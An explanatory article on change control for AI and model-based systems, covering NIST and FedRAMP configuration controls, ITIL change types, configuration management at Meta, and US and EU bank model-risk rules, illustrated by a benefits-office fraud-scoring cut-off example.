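# Change control for AI systems: reviewing changes to objectives, thresholds, permissions, models and data sources

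## What is change control, and what can change in an AI system?

Change control is a set of procedures for recording proposed changes to a system, assessing their likely effects, and approving or rejecting them before they take effect. Others can later use the records to trace what changed, when, and on whose authority. VITA's *Change Control*, a glossary entry from Virginia's state IT agency, describes a management process that provides "control and traceability for all changes" to a system. Software companies, banks, medical device makers and public agencies use versions of change control.

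Change control is harder for AI systems because people can alter what a system does without rewriting its program. They can edit a number, a sentence of instructions or a link to a database, and the same code will then produce different decisions. An organisation that reviews only code will miss those edits.

A hypothetical benefits office uses a tool that scores every claim between 0 and 1, based on the claim form and on tax and housing records. When a score reaches a cut-off, the tool flags the claim and an investigator opens a case.

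### The basic terms

The baseline is the approved version of a system, against which people compare any change. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines a *baseline configuration* as a documented set of specifications, formally reviewed and agreed on at a given point in time, that can change only through change control. For the benefits tool, the baseline would list the trained model, the cut-off, the data feeds and the staff who may edit each of them. Without that document, nobody can be sure what a later edit changed.

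A reviewer examines a proposed change and reports what it is likely to do. An approver has the authority to accept or refuse the change and answers for the decision. One person may hold both roles in a small team, but separation of duties (SoD) requires approval from someone other than the person who made the change. NIST's glossary entry for *SoD* gives the example that the person who authorises a paycheck should not also be able to prepare it.

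A stricter form is dual authorisation, or two-person control. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the catalogue of safeguards that US federal agencies work from, defines this as allowing a change only if two qualified people approve and implement it. It also suggests rotating the duty among staff to make collusion harder. In practice, dual authorisation is optional. FedRAMP's *Configuration Management (CM)*, which marks which of these controls apply to cloud services sold to US agencies, assigns an impact analysis before each change to three classes of service, a formal change process to two, and dual authorisation to none.

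Suppose a manager at the benefits office wants to catch more fraud and proposes a lower cut-off. The manager writes down the new value and the reason for it, and an analyst estimates how many more claims the tool will flag. A separate team then runs past claims with known outcomes through the tool at both cut-offs. This step is called validation, in which people who did not develop a model test whether it is sound and fit for its use. A technician makes the edit only after the approver has read the results and approved the change.

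Rollback means returning a system to its previous approved version. It works only if someone kept that version, which for NIST includes the configuration files, configuration records and documentation as well as the software. *AI Application Operations* (2026), a framework for running AI systems inside organisations, recommends that teams commit to their rollback criteria in advance. The benefits office might decide before release that it will restore the old cut-off if flags more than double in the first week. Deciding early helps because a team that has just launched a change has reasons to delay reversing it. Rollback is limited, though, because restoring the old setting does not recall letters that investigators have already sent.

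### Six things that can change

People can change an automated system in at least six ways, and most of them leave the program code alone.

| What changes | An everyday example | What someone edits |
|---|---|---|
| Objective: what the system is built or trained to achieve | A route planner starts to favour the cheapest journey over the fastest | Weights in a scoring formula, a training reward, or a written instruction |
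| Decision threshold: the score at which an output turns into an action | An email filter sends messages to junk at a score of 0.6, where it used to wait for 0.8 | One number |
| Permission: what the system, or a person working on it, may read, change or do | An office assistant that could only draft emails can now send them | An entry in an access list |
| Model: the trained component that produces the outputs | A shop's chatbot moves to its supplier's newer model | A version name, or nothing at all if the supplier makes the switch |
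| System prompt: standing instructions that a language model receives before the user's own words | The shop tells its chatbot not to promise refunds | A sentence of plain English |
| Data source: a feed, table or document collection that the system trains on or reads while working | A weather app switches to a different forecasting service | An address or a table name |

Training a new model, or retraining an old one towards a new objective, takes engineering work. The other changes can take minutes, and the person making them need not be a programmer. A new permission is unusual because it may leave the system's outputs unchanged, as when an assistant writes the same email as before but a customer now receives it.

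A mature machine learning system can have far more lines of configuration than of traditional code, according to Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015), who drew on Google's experience in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. They saw researchers and engineers treat configuration as an afterthought, sometimes without testing it at all. They recommended giving configuration the same full review as code and making it easy to see how two models' configurations differ.

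Language models have added more places where an AI system can change. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts changes to deployed models into three layers. The model layer covers the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. The system layer holds the system prompt, safety classifiers, document retrieval, access to tools and the routing of requests between models. At the surface layer, a company's chatbot may behave differently from the version it sells to developers, or one model may replace another mid-session. The paper notes that governance frameworks mostly cover the model layer, while many changes happen in the system layer. It also documents how the Chinese developer DeepSeek has kept the name "deepseek-chat" in service since May 2024 while moving it through several versions of the underlying model, without customers having to edit anything.

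Official definitions are only starting to cover AI systems. NIST's entry for *configuration control* covers modifications to hardware, firmware, software and documentation, a list with no obvious place for a training set or a prompt. A NIST discussion draft on predictive AI (2026) widens the baseline to include data and pipeline configurations and the model's own configuration files. It also extends the principle of least privilege, under which everyone gets only the access their job requires, to AI agents and other software services. The draft is still an outline, and the project page lists no later version as of October 2026. The page is titled *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, following a September 2026 executive order that told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

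*Update Opacity* (2026) similarly lists changes that may affect a high-risk system's compliance with the EU's AI Act, including new data sources, re-labelled data, new thresholds and software library upgrades. The Act uses the term "substantial modification" for changes that can require a new legal assessment.

### One number and a thousand more investigations

The benefits office receives 10,000 claims, of which 200 are fraudulent and 9,800 are honest. At the old cut-off the tool catches 80% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. At the lower cut-off it catches 90% and wrongly flags 15%.

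| | Old cut-off | Lower cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims flagged, of 200 | 160 | 180 |
| Honest claims flagged, of 9,800 | 490 | 1,470 |
| Total flags | 650 | 1,650 |
| Share of flags that are correct | about 25% | about 11% |

The change raises fraud detection from 80% to 90%, but the office investigates 1,000 more people to find 20 more frauds, and the other 980 have done nothing wrong. Honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to 1, so a modest rise in the error rate among honest claimants adds far more mistaken investigations than detected frauds. A manager who hears only about the higher detection rate will probably approve the change.

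The result may be even worse if the number of investigators stays the same. Suppose they can handle 650 cases. At the old cut-off, they investigate every flagged case and find 160 frauds. At the lower cut-off, if they pick flagged cases at random, about 11% of their 650 cases are fraudulent, so they find roughly 71. Working from the highest score down would avoid most of this loss. The effect of the change therefore depends partly on how an office sorts its queue, which is not specified in the tool.

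Public agencies have changed thresholds out of public view, and whether such a change is a technical adjustment or a change of policy matters a good deal in law. US agencies must often publish a proposed rule and invite comments before adopting it. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that an update which significantly alters a system's behaviour can amount to a change in the underlying rule, and should then go through a real process. It also accepts that requiring full process for every minor adjustment would freeze the use of AI, so the requirements should grow with the significance of the change. Significant changes are hard to identify. One test the paper offers is whether an update changes the factors that drive the outputs. By that test alone, the benefits office's new cut-off would look minor because the tool weighs the same facts in the same way, but it would look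 significant if judged by the number of people affected.

### Why the effects are hard to predict

Lowering a cut-off is one of the easier changes to forecast. The model stays fixed, so an analyst can rerun old claims and count how many the new cut-off would flag. But the office knows the true outcome only for claims it investigated, so it needs to investigate a random sample of the rest to estimate what the tool misses. Changes to the model or its data are much harder to forecast.

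Sculley and colleagues gave the standard account of why changing one input to a model can affect how it uses the others. Training sets the weights on all the inputs together, so each weight depends on what the other inputs contribute. If the distribution of one input shifts, the weights on all the others may change when the model retrains. Adding or removing an input can have the same effect. They named this the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything", and also applied it to learning settings, sampling methods and the selection of training data.

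For example, the housing department might start including service charges in the rent figures it sends to the benefits office. At the next retraining, rent would be less informative, so the model would give more weight to household size. Scores for large families would rise, although nobody had proposed treating them differently and nobody at the benefits office had edited anything.

Corrections can do damage too. A model trained on a consistently wrong input has probably adapted to the error, and Sculley and colleagues warn that fixing the input silently will then have sudden effects. For example, if the tax feed has always overstated the wages of weekly-paid workers by a tenth, the model has learned that a gap of a tenth between declared and recorded wages is normal for them. When the tax office repairs the feed, a worker who hides a tenth of their wages will look normal, so the more accurate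 data makes the tool worse. One protection is to keep a frozen copy of the feed and move to the corrected one only after testing, though the tool will use stale data in the meantime.

Their warning about thresholds follows from the same reasoning. People often set a cut-off by hand for one version of a model, and it may no longer be valid when the model updates on new data. Suppose the benefits office retrains its tool, and the new model ranks claims exactly as well as the old one but gives all of them slightly higher scores. At the unchanged cut-off, it could now flag 90% of fraudulent claims and 15% of honest ones. The office would then have its 1,650 flags without any recorded change to the cut-off.

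Anyone who buys scores from a supplier faces this problem. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide describes a service that scores text and images from 0 to 1 for categories of harmful content, and customers can base their own rules on those scores. In the guide's example, a frame from a war film scores about 0.86 for violence. A website that blocks images at 0.85 would block that frame, but a small downward shift in the scoring would let it through. OpenAI tells customers that it plans to upgrade the underlying model continuously and that rules relying on the scores may need recalibration. Sculley and colleagues suggested recalculating the threshold from data held back from training. That helps, but the threshold then changes without anyone proposing it, so reviewers have to approve the method of calculation and some limits on the threshold's value.

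A change can also have effects outside the system. Other software may use a model's output without the model's owners knowing. Sculley and colleagues call such software an undeclared consumer. If the housing department had quietly begun to delay applications from anyone with a fraud flag, the lower cut-off would delay about a thousand more applications. A model can also affect its own future training data. The benefits tool learns from investigated claims, so a new cut-off changes which claims the next version learns from.

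The way a language model interprets an instruction can change. *AI Assurance* (2026) treats a prompt as a specification of behaviour, which a replacement model may interpret differently. A user's question may pass through separate prompts that check safety, work out what the user wants, rewrite the query, draw an answer from documents and format it. Changing the model means validating each prompt again. *Governing Technical Debt in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes an insurance workflow in which separate AI agents for car, home and life policies ran one after another. The design was sound, but a change to one step could mean retesting the whole chain.

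The CACE principle comes from experience, and Sculley and colleagues did not measure how often small changes have large effects. Many edits surely do very little. NIST writes more cautiously in its draft that minor configuration changes "could significantly alter model behavior" and so call for an impact analysis. That possibility justifies the analysis, because an edit's size is a poor guide to how much it will affect the system.

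### What approval leaves open

Change control checks that someone considered a change, but it does not guarantee that the change is wise. The approver at the benefits office could study the figures, accept 980 more investigations of honest people to catch 20 more frauds, and sign, all while following the procedure correctly. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on what a fraudulent claim costs and on what an investigation does to an honest claimant, especially if payments stop while it runs. The procedure does record who accepted those numbers, and a claimant's lawyer or an auditor can use that record to challenge the decision.

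Change control also does not catch changes that happen without anyone altering the system. Suppose the number of fraudulent claims falls from 200 to 100 in 10,000 while the cut-off stays the same. The tool now flags 80 fraudulent claims and 495 honest ones, and the share of correct flags drops from about 25% to about 14%. No one has filed a change request, so there is nothing to review. The office will notice the drop only if someone is tracking how many flags are correct.

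## How does a software change get reviewed and approved?

A change usually passes through a fixed series of steps, and at each one somebody makes a written record and somebody has a chance to stop the change. Suppose the manager at the benefits office proposes to lower the cut-off from 0.80 to 0.70. The edit would take a few seconds, but the review could take a month or more, mostly because nobody at the office knows much about the claims that score between those two numbers.

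### A lower cut-off, from request to closure

| Step | What someone writes down | What would stop the change |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The old value, the new value, the reason, the requester's name and the result that would count as success | The manager cannot say how much more fraud would justify how many more investigations |
| Impact analysis | Expected flags, correct and mistaken; the extra work for investigators; other systems that read the flag | Nobody can estimate the mistaken flags, or another department turns out to act on them |
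| Test against the baseline | Results at 0.80 and at 0.70, on the same claims and the same model version | Results fall short of the success measure in the request |
| Review | The reviewer's name, findings and objections, with the replies | The reviewer also wrote the change, or cannot reproduce the figures |
| Approval | The decision, the exact value, any conditions and the rollback criteria | The approver refuses or sends the request back |
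| Staged rollout | Which claims get the new cut-off, from what date, and who made the edit | The live value differs from the approved one |
| Monitoring | Weekly flags, investigation outcomes and complaints | The figures meet a rollback criterion |
| Rollback or closure | The final value, and how the results compared with the forecast | The request stays open until the baseline matches the live system |

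The totals already make this change look expensive, since the office would open 1,000 more investigations to find 20 more frauds. The analyst should also calculate the success rate for the extra cases alone, which is 2%, compared with about 25% for the cases the office opens now. Fraud also makes up 2% of all claims, but the score still provides some information about the extra cases. If investigators picked at random from the 9,350 claims that the tool currently does not flag, they would find fraud in only about 0.4% of them.

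The percentages in this made-up example would be hard to get in a real office. Past cases that began with a tip-off probably contain more fraud than the rest, so the office has to investigate a random sample of claims from between the two cut-offs. If investigators check 200 and find 4 frauds, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 5%. Even the top of that wide range is far below 25%, which may be all the approver needs to know. The drawback is that investigators also have to check 196 honest people.

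The reviewer should rerun the analysis from the saved claims and the saved model, since someone who reads only the summary can check little beyond its arithmetic. The reviewer should also check whether the extra flags fall mostly on one group, such as large families. The approver should be someone who answers for the investigators' time and the treatment of claimants as well as for fraud.

Suppose the approver agrees to a month's trial on a random tenth of new claims, and the office receives 10,000 claims a month. The trial group would produce about 165 flags instead of 65 under the old cut-off, and the office would see that rise within a week or two. But the trial should catch only 2 extra frauds, too few to detect when the number of fraudulent claims in a group of 1,000 could easily be 15 or 25 by chance. To estimate the benefit, the office has to rely on the earlier sample or run the trial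 much longer.

Offices that are uneasy about treating identical claims differently can run the new cut-off without acting on its results and log which claims it would have flagged. This doesn't affect claimants, but the log shows only how many flags to expect, not how many would be correct.

The rollback criteria have to fit the forecast. Flags should rise about two and a half times, so a rule to roll back if they more than double would trigger even if everything went as planned, though it might suit a routine edit. A better rule for the trial group would be to roll back if there are more than 200 flags in the month or the backlog exceeds two weeks. If the office does roll back, someone must also review, one by one, the cases of roughly 98 honest people whom the old cut-off would not have flagged.

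### What NIST's controls require

Much of this sequence appears in more general terms in NIST's catalogue of safeguards. The current release, 5.2.0, dates from August 2025, when NIST (2025) revised the catalogue to improve the security and reliability of software updates and patches. Three of its controls bear most directly on approval, and FedRAMP publishes their current text:

- CM-3, configuration change control: the organisation decides which types of change it will control and documents them. It reviews each proposed change and approves or rejects it with explicit regard to security and privacy. It documents the decision, carries out the approved changes, keeps records for a set period and monitors the activity. A designated group oversees all this and meets on a schedule or when certain conditions arise.
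- CM-4, impact analyses: staff analyse a change for possible effects on security and privacy before they make it. Optional additions are to do this in a separate test environment and to verify afterwards that the affected safeguards still work.
- CM-5, access restrictions for change: the organisation defines, documents, approves and enforces limits on who can make changes, both physically and through the software. Additions include automatic audit records and a regular review of who may alter the live system.

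A committee called a change advisory board often oversees changes. In its commentary on the control, reprinted in CSF Tools' *CM-3*, NIST suggests including developers on the board for new systems and major upgrades. It also extends change control to unscheduled and unauthorised changes, so an edit nobody requested still falls under the process once someone finds it.

An office could satisfy all three controls and still miss how the lower cut-off affects accuracy and fairness. CM-3 lets the organisation decide which types of change to control. If the benefits office lists software releases and server settings but not cut-offs, the manager can make the edit alone without breaking any rule. CM-4's analysis covers security and privacy, and a lower cut-off exposes no data to outsiders and gives attackers no new way in. It arguably affects privacy, since investigators would open the records of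 1,000 more people, but CM-4 doesn't require anyone to count how many of those people are honest. The office itself has to add accuracy and fairness to the analysis.

The catalogue also leaves blanks for each organisation to fill in, such as how long to keep records, how often the board meets and how many earlier baselines to retain for rollback. The U.S. Department of Education's *Information Technology (IT) Configuration Management (CM) Standard* (2025), for example, combines the NIST controls with the department's own values for these blanks. Two agencies can therefore both follow CM-3 but keep change records for very different lengths of time.

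### How far the AI overlays had got

NIST has been working on versions of the catalogue, called control overlays, for AI systems. An overlay selects controls for one kind of system, modifies them, adds guidance and can fill in some of the blanks in the controls. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* lists résumé review and credit underwriting as examples of predictive AI, so the benefits tool would presumably fall under the predictive overlay.

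The work is behind schedule. NIST first aimed to issue a public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it published an annotated outline instead, with drafts to follow by the third fiscal quarter, which ended in June. In May, NIST manager Victoria Pillitteri said she expected the predictive AI draft in the summer and the draft on AI agents by early autumn, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026). By late October, NIST had posted neither draft on its project page. It plans five volumes, all final in 2027 if resources allow.

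The outline offers useful but limited guidance on changes to models. NIST would expand the impact analysis to cover model behaviour and overall risk, and warns that configuration changes can introduce bias or make outputs less accurate. An analyst who followed that guidance would have good reason to count the mistaken flags. NIST also proposes a new vulnerability scan after any significant change to a model or its pipeline, the chain of programs that feeds data to it. Organisations would define their own quality metrics, and NIST does not expect them to deploy a model that fails to meet them.

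For data, the impact analysis would cover the pipeline, and monitoring tools would track interactions with every data set used in training. NIST also suggests giving each training pipeline its own identity, with access only to specified data sets. Investigators could then tell from a log which process altered a table, which they could not do if several processes shared an account.

NIST's outline has no guidance on prompts, which is unsurprising because it covers predictive AI. The planned volume on generative AI would be the natural place for that guidance. The more serious gap is that the outline mentions CM-3 and CM-5 only by name, in a list of controls that NIST may add later. One of the outline's two example workflows is a hiring tool that an employer updates after interviews and hires. Someone has to decide whether each update needs approval, and NIST has not yet published AI-specific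 guidance on that decision.

### Standard, normal and emergency changes

Running all eight steps for every edit would be impractical, so most IT departments sort changes into three types, following ITIL, a widely used set of practices for managing IT services. *Change Enablement*, a staff guide from the university Metro State, gives typical definitions. A standard change is low-risk and routine, follows a documented procedure, and is approved in advance. A normal change is scheduled, assessed and authorised, with more assessment if it is riskier. An emergency change has to happen as soon as possible, for example to resolve a major incident.

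At the benefits office, giving a new investigator the usual access to the queue could be a standard change. The lower cut-off is a normal change. If the tax feed broke and the tool began to flag every claimant, switching the tool off would be an emergency change.

A change's classification determines who reviews it. ServiceNow's *Change types*, a manual for change-management software used by many IT departments, explains that standard changes skip both peer approval and the advisory board. To qualify, a change needs repeatable steps and a proven history of success. Twenty cut-off edits made with the same steps and no outages would be little evidence that the tool flagged the right people, even though they could seem to meet that test. An office that wants to pre-approve small adjustments would do better to limit their effect, such as by requiring a forecast change of less than 5% in weekly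 flags.

Even normal changes don't all need a board's approval. Metro State's guide follows ITIL 4, which it says encourages peer review or automated testing to keep work moving, with the board advising on high-impact changes. Whether a board catches more mistakes than a colleague does has to be tested.

Under FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), which covers US government cloud services, a provider first decides whether a change is significant. A significant change that would move the service into a different certification class needs a new assessment. The provider classifies any other significant change as routine and recurring, transformative, or, if it fits neither definition, adaptive. This default category is sensible because it stops significant changes from escaping the rules by failing to fit a definition. Providers previously had to give 30 days' notice of every significant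 change and now do so only for transformative ones, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). The weakness is that providers classify their own changes and have an obvious reason to avoid the transformative label, which brings a month's delay. FedRAMP requires them to keep auditable records, so someone can at least check their classifications later.

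Emergency changes are harder to police. An organisation cannot ban them, because people sometimes have to change settings under pressure. Google's *Configuration Design and Best Practices* treats a configuration system that staff can adjust simply and safely as essential during an incident. But people who are merely in a hurry will also use a route with less paperwork. The change control process should therefore cover emergency changes, and Tarleton State University's *CM-3* includes them, along with the authorisation of exceptions, among the matters its process should address.

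Several rules help keep the emergency route from becoming the usual one. The organisation can define an emergency as harm that is already happening, so a minister's deadline does not count. It can still require a second person's agreement, by telephone if necessary. The most effective rule is probably an expiry date. If an emergency setting lapses after three days unless a normal request is approved, people gain very little by skipping review. The usual approvers examine the change afterwards and also ask whether it was an emergency. Someone should count emergency changes. If their share of all changes climbs from 2% to 20% in a year, either people are abusing the route or the normal one has become too slow.

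Emergencies often require undoing a change, so the office can also reduce the number that need a fresh decision by making a return to the last approved baseline a standard change that any technician on duty may carry out. The technician has to restore the whole baseline, though. If the office has retrained the model since it last used a cut-off of 0.80, restoring only the cut-off may produce new behaviour that nobody has tested.

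### Rules that the tools enforce

A written policy works only if people remember it and choose to follow it, so many organisations build the rules into the tools that carry out changes. They usually start with version control, software such as git that stores every version of a file and records who changed it and when. The cut-off is stored as a line in a text file, for example `flag_cutoff = 0.80`. A technician who wants to change it proposes an edit, which shows the old line next to the new one. Automated tests run, and the system will not accept the edit until someone else has approved it. A deployment program then copies the new file to the live tool.

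A second file lists the owners of each setting. The owners of the cut-off might be the head of claims and a member of the validation team, while edits to the address of the tax feed would need approval from someone on the data team. The system automatically requests the owners' approval and blocks the edit until they give it. The resulting history of edits and approvals supplies much of the evidence that auditors want under standards such as SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001.

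A technician who can log in to the live system and type a new number can bypass this review. The office therefore removes that right from individual staff accounts, so only the deployment program can make changes. FedRAMP expects two of its classes of service to limit and periodically review the right to change live systems. Class D, which has the longest list of controls, is the only class expected to have software that blocks unapproved changes, so many services can meet the rules while relying on staff to wait for approval.

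People can get around the block. An author who can edit the list of owners can add a friend to it, so the list needs its own owners. Administrators can usually switch the protection off, so the office should at least alert someone else when they do. Many settings are also kept outside version control, in a database table or on a supplier's website. A scheduled program can compare their live values with the approved ones and report any difference. NIST's catalogue includes optional controls for detecting unauthorised changes and responding to them automatically. But a program that automatically restores the approved value every hour will also undo an emergency fix unless someone has recorded the fix as approved.

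Facebook was an early large-scale example of treating settings as strictly as code. *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (Tang et al., 2015) describes the tools the company built to do this. Thousands of engineers were making thousands of configuration changes a day, and configuration errors were a major source of outages. Settings changed even more often than code, which the company was already releasing daily, according to a later summary of the paper. Engineers kept the settings in git, reviewed edits as they would review code, and tried changes on a small part of the system before releasing them everywhere.

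The speed of changes made the review more important. The company, now called Meta, still uses Configerator, one of the tools in the 2015 paper. Meta's *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale* reports that more than 99% of its thousands of services depend on Configerator and that an edit, good or bad, can reach over a million servers in seconds. Meta's *Limiting the Blast Radius* adds that recovery takes longer when a bad edit also disables the internal tools that engineers need to find and reverse it. Meta responded by building further checks for bad changes that get past validation. On a 2026 Meta podcast, an engineer called configuration changes "uniquely dangerous", partly because, unlike new code, they have no predictable moment of release.

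The benefits office could copy most of this, but it would need different health checks. A bad setting on a website often shows up within minutes as errors or slow pages. But with the cut-off at 0.70, the benefits tool would run at its usual speed and report no errors, so it would pass every technical check. The office would have to set up the staged rollout to track the number of flags and the size of the backlog, then wait weeks or months for investigators to establish how many flags were correct.

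## When must a bank or trading firm review a change to a model?

Banks have dealt with slow feedback for decades, because a loan that a model approves today may take years to go bad. Their regulators therefore want people other than the developers to test a model before a bank relies on it. US regulators largely let each bank decide whether a later change needs a fresh test, and in April 2026 they loosened the guidance that banks follow. In the EU, a bank needs permission to change the model behind its capital requirement if the change would lower the result by a set percentage or more. EU trading firms must have a designated person review any material change to their live trading systems before making it.

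### Model risk and effective challenge

Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions that rely on a model's output. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* in 2011. The guidance, which bankers call SR 11-7, traces model risk to two causes. A model may contain errors, or people may misuse a sound model, for example by applying it to a product it was not built for. A bank can therefore create model risk by changing how it uses a model's output, even if the model stays the same.

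The main safeguard is effective challenge, meaning critical analysis by informed people who can find a model's limitations and get it changed. These reviewers need the right incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus depends on the launch date has the wrong incentives, and a junior analyst whom the head of lending can ignore lacks influence.

The people who use a model are poor substitutes for validators. The Federal Reserve and OCC warned that users are less likely to challenge an outcome that works to their advantage. For example, a lending team that earns commission on volume will complain about a model that rejects too many applicants but not about one that accepts too many. If the bank changes its models mainly in response to these complaints, the models will drift towards accepting more applicants, even if every complaint is justified.

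Validators can't examine every model equally closely, so they need to rank them. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, ranks models by materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much a model's output matters to the bank's business decisions, and one measure of it is portfolio size. Purpose is what the model is for and how important that is, so a model that helps meet a regulatory requirement usually counts as riskier than one that doesn't. Either can be enough to justify close oversight. A model that scores $20 billion of mortgages would qualify through exposure, and a capital model for a small portfolio might qualify through purpose. The bank may only need to list a model that chooses which customers receive a leaflet, and monitor its performance.

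A reviewer has to rank changes as well as models, but neither US document contains a test for when a change is material. Each bank has to write its own, so two banks could disagree about whether the same edit to the same kind of model needs validation.

### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

Under SR 11-7, banks were to validate material changes in a model's structure or technique, and all redevelopment, before implementation. Recalibration, which re-estimates a model's numbers without redesigning it, called for independent review. Banks were also to compare the forecasts of the original and adjusted models with what happened. If the adjusted model did no better, it probably needed more work before it replaced the original.

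The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. The new text is much shorter and omits several of the earlier specific expectations.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Validating a change | Before implementation, for material changes in structure or technique and for all redevelopment | Timing, nature and frequency of validation vary with several factors, including the frequency and scope of changes |
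| Use before validation | Temporary exceptions, with controls such as deadlines and limits on use | Possible where, for example, the business need is urgent, with controls such as limits on use or closer monitoring |
| Independence | Validators generally have no responsibility for developing or using the model and no stake in the result | Enough independence to stay objective, with more weight on the rigour of the review than on organisational structure |
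| Periodic review | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Changes to code | Only approved people can alter it, and a log records every change | No specific provision |
| Banks in view | All banks, with less expected of those that use few models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Outside the scope |

The omission in the first row matters most for change control. SR 26-2 still expects validation "generally" before a model's first use, but sets no matching expectation for a material change to a model already in service. It lists changes only as one factor in when and how a bank validates. A bank could read that wording as a reason for more checking of a model that retrains every week, because it has more chances to go wrong, or for lighter checking, because nobody can complete a full validation in a week.

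SR 26-2, like SR 11-7 before it, allows a bank to use a model before validation is complete if the need is urgent. For example, if house prices fell suddenly, a bank could rebuild its mortgage model in a fortnight and start using it before the validators finished. But SR 11-7 listed a timeline for completing the validation among the controls on such an exception, while the example controls in SR 26-2 don't include a deadline. A bank can still set one in its own policy, and it should, for the same reason that an emergency change needs an expiry date.

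The regulators also wrote that non-compliance with SR 26-2 "will not result in supervisory criticism". SR 11-7 was also non-binding guidance, but banks had treated it as something examiners would hold them to. A footnote in SR 26-2 still allows supervisory action for violations of law, or for unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. The summary in the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) is slightly narrower, saying that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism. An examiner would therefore have to connect an unvalidated change to one of those failings before criticizing the bank for it.

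The guidance excludes only some AI. It still covers a conventional machine learning model that estimates default risk, but not a language model that reads loan applications and recommends a decision. For excluded systems, the regulators refer banks to their general risk management and governance practices. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also announced a coming request for information on banks' use of AI and withdrew 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring.

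### Does the guidance cover a cut-off?

Suppose a bank rejects anyone whose estimated chance of default is above 5%. SR 26-2 doesn't mention cut-offs like this, so we can only infer whether it covers them.

SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates. It excludes deterministic rule-based processes that have no such theories underpinning their "design or use". On its own, "reject above 5%" is a simple deterministic rule. If a sales director chose 5% to meet a lending target, the bank could reasonably treat the rule as excluded. If analysts chose 5% by estimating profits and losses at every possible value, statistical and economic theory underpins the rule's design, and the exclusion is harder to apply. The cut-off with less analysis behind it would then get less review, which would be a strange result.

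It makes more sense to treat the cut-off as part of how the bank uses the model. Suppose the bank raises it from 5% to 8%. The bank used to reject nearly everyone between those two figures, so it has few records of whether such people repay, and its validators will have tested the model mostly on safer borrowers. The bank now relies on the model for the borrowers it has the least evidence about. SR 26-2 recommends considering additional analysis when a bank extends a model beyond its original application, and raising the cut-off arguably does that. A bank could reply that the model's application was always to decide who gets a loan.

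Reviewers had a somewhat better argument for treating a cut-off as part of the model under the 2011 text, SR 11-7. It described a model as having three components, the last of which turns estimates into useful business information. An accept-or-reject flag fits that description fairly well. Under the new definition, a bank that wants its cut-offs reviewed would be wise to name them in its own policy.

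### What banks gain and lose from looser guidance

The main complaint about SR 11-7 concerned how people applied it. According to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), industry feedback and recent OCC commentary indicated that banks and examiners were treating it as more prescriptive than intended, especially at community banks. A small bank could spend much of its validation budget on annual reviews of models that barely affected its business.

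Review can also make a bank less safe for a while. If a mortgage model underestimates losses and validators take six months to review the correction, the bank keeps using the uncorrected model for those six months. Validators have more time for major changes if they can postpone work on minor ones.

However, the guidance no longer includes the parts that were easiest to check. An examiner can establish in an afternoon whether a bank validated a redeveloped model before launch, but judging whether the review was rigorous enough for that bank's "risk profile" takes much longer. Orrick calls the weaker emphasis on independent validation a notable shift and suggests that banks revisit policies built around fixed validation cycles and structural independence. Some banks will presumably cut validation staff or scheduled validations. A bank under pressure to launch could also call almost any launch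 an urgent business need, a term that SR 26-2 doesn't define.

Some of the criticism concerns supervision more broadly. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reported that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee had urged regulators to scrap recent policies that set a higher threshold for supervisory criticism, warning that the policies could obstruct oversight of AI-enabled risks. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argued that banks still have to face the risks of generative AI despite the lack of guidance. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, was less concerned, writing that examiners already have tools they can use.

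Regulators have since started to fill the gap, mostly with guidance for examiners. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the umbrella group for state regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of US banks, published the questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI. In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for evaluating banks' use of AI, which covers agentic systems, testing and extensions to model risk management. Newsroom America (2026) reported that the framework is a resource for examiners and does not set new expectations for banks.

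The argument for speed is strongest when a change corrects a known fault or makes the bank more cautious. It is much weaker when the change lets the bank lend more or hold less capital, because the people who want the change then have the least reason to look for its flaws. The EU's rules distinguish between these two kinds of change, at least for capital, but SR 26-2 does not.

### The EU's percentage tests

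A bank must fund part of its lending with shareholders' money and similar capital that can absorb losses. To calculate how much, it gives each loan a risk weight. A €100,000 mortgage with a risk weight of 20% counts as €20,000, and the sum of these figures is the bank's risk-weighted exposure amount. The bank must hold capital of at least 8% of that total, plus extra buffers. With permission, it can use its own ratings models to calculate the risk weights, under the internal ratings-based approach. This gives it an incentive to prefer models that make its loans look safe.

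The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014) sorts changes to these models into three classes:

- Prior approval. The bank needs its supervisor's permission if the change lowers the group's total risk-weighted exposures for credit by 1.5%, or lowers those that the model covers by 15% or more.
- Notice before. The bank must tell its supervisor at least two months ahead if the change lowers the exposures that the model covers by at least 5%, but does not reach the approval tests.
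- Notice after. The bank reports all other changes once they are in place, at least once a year.

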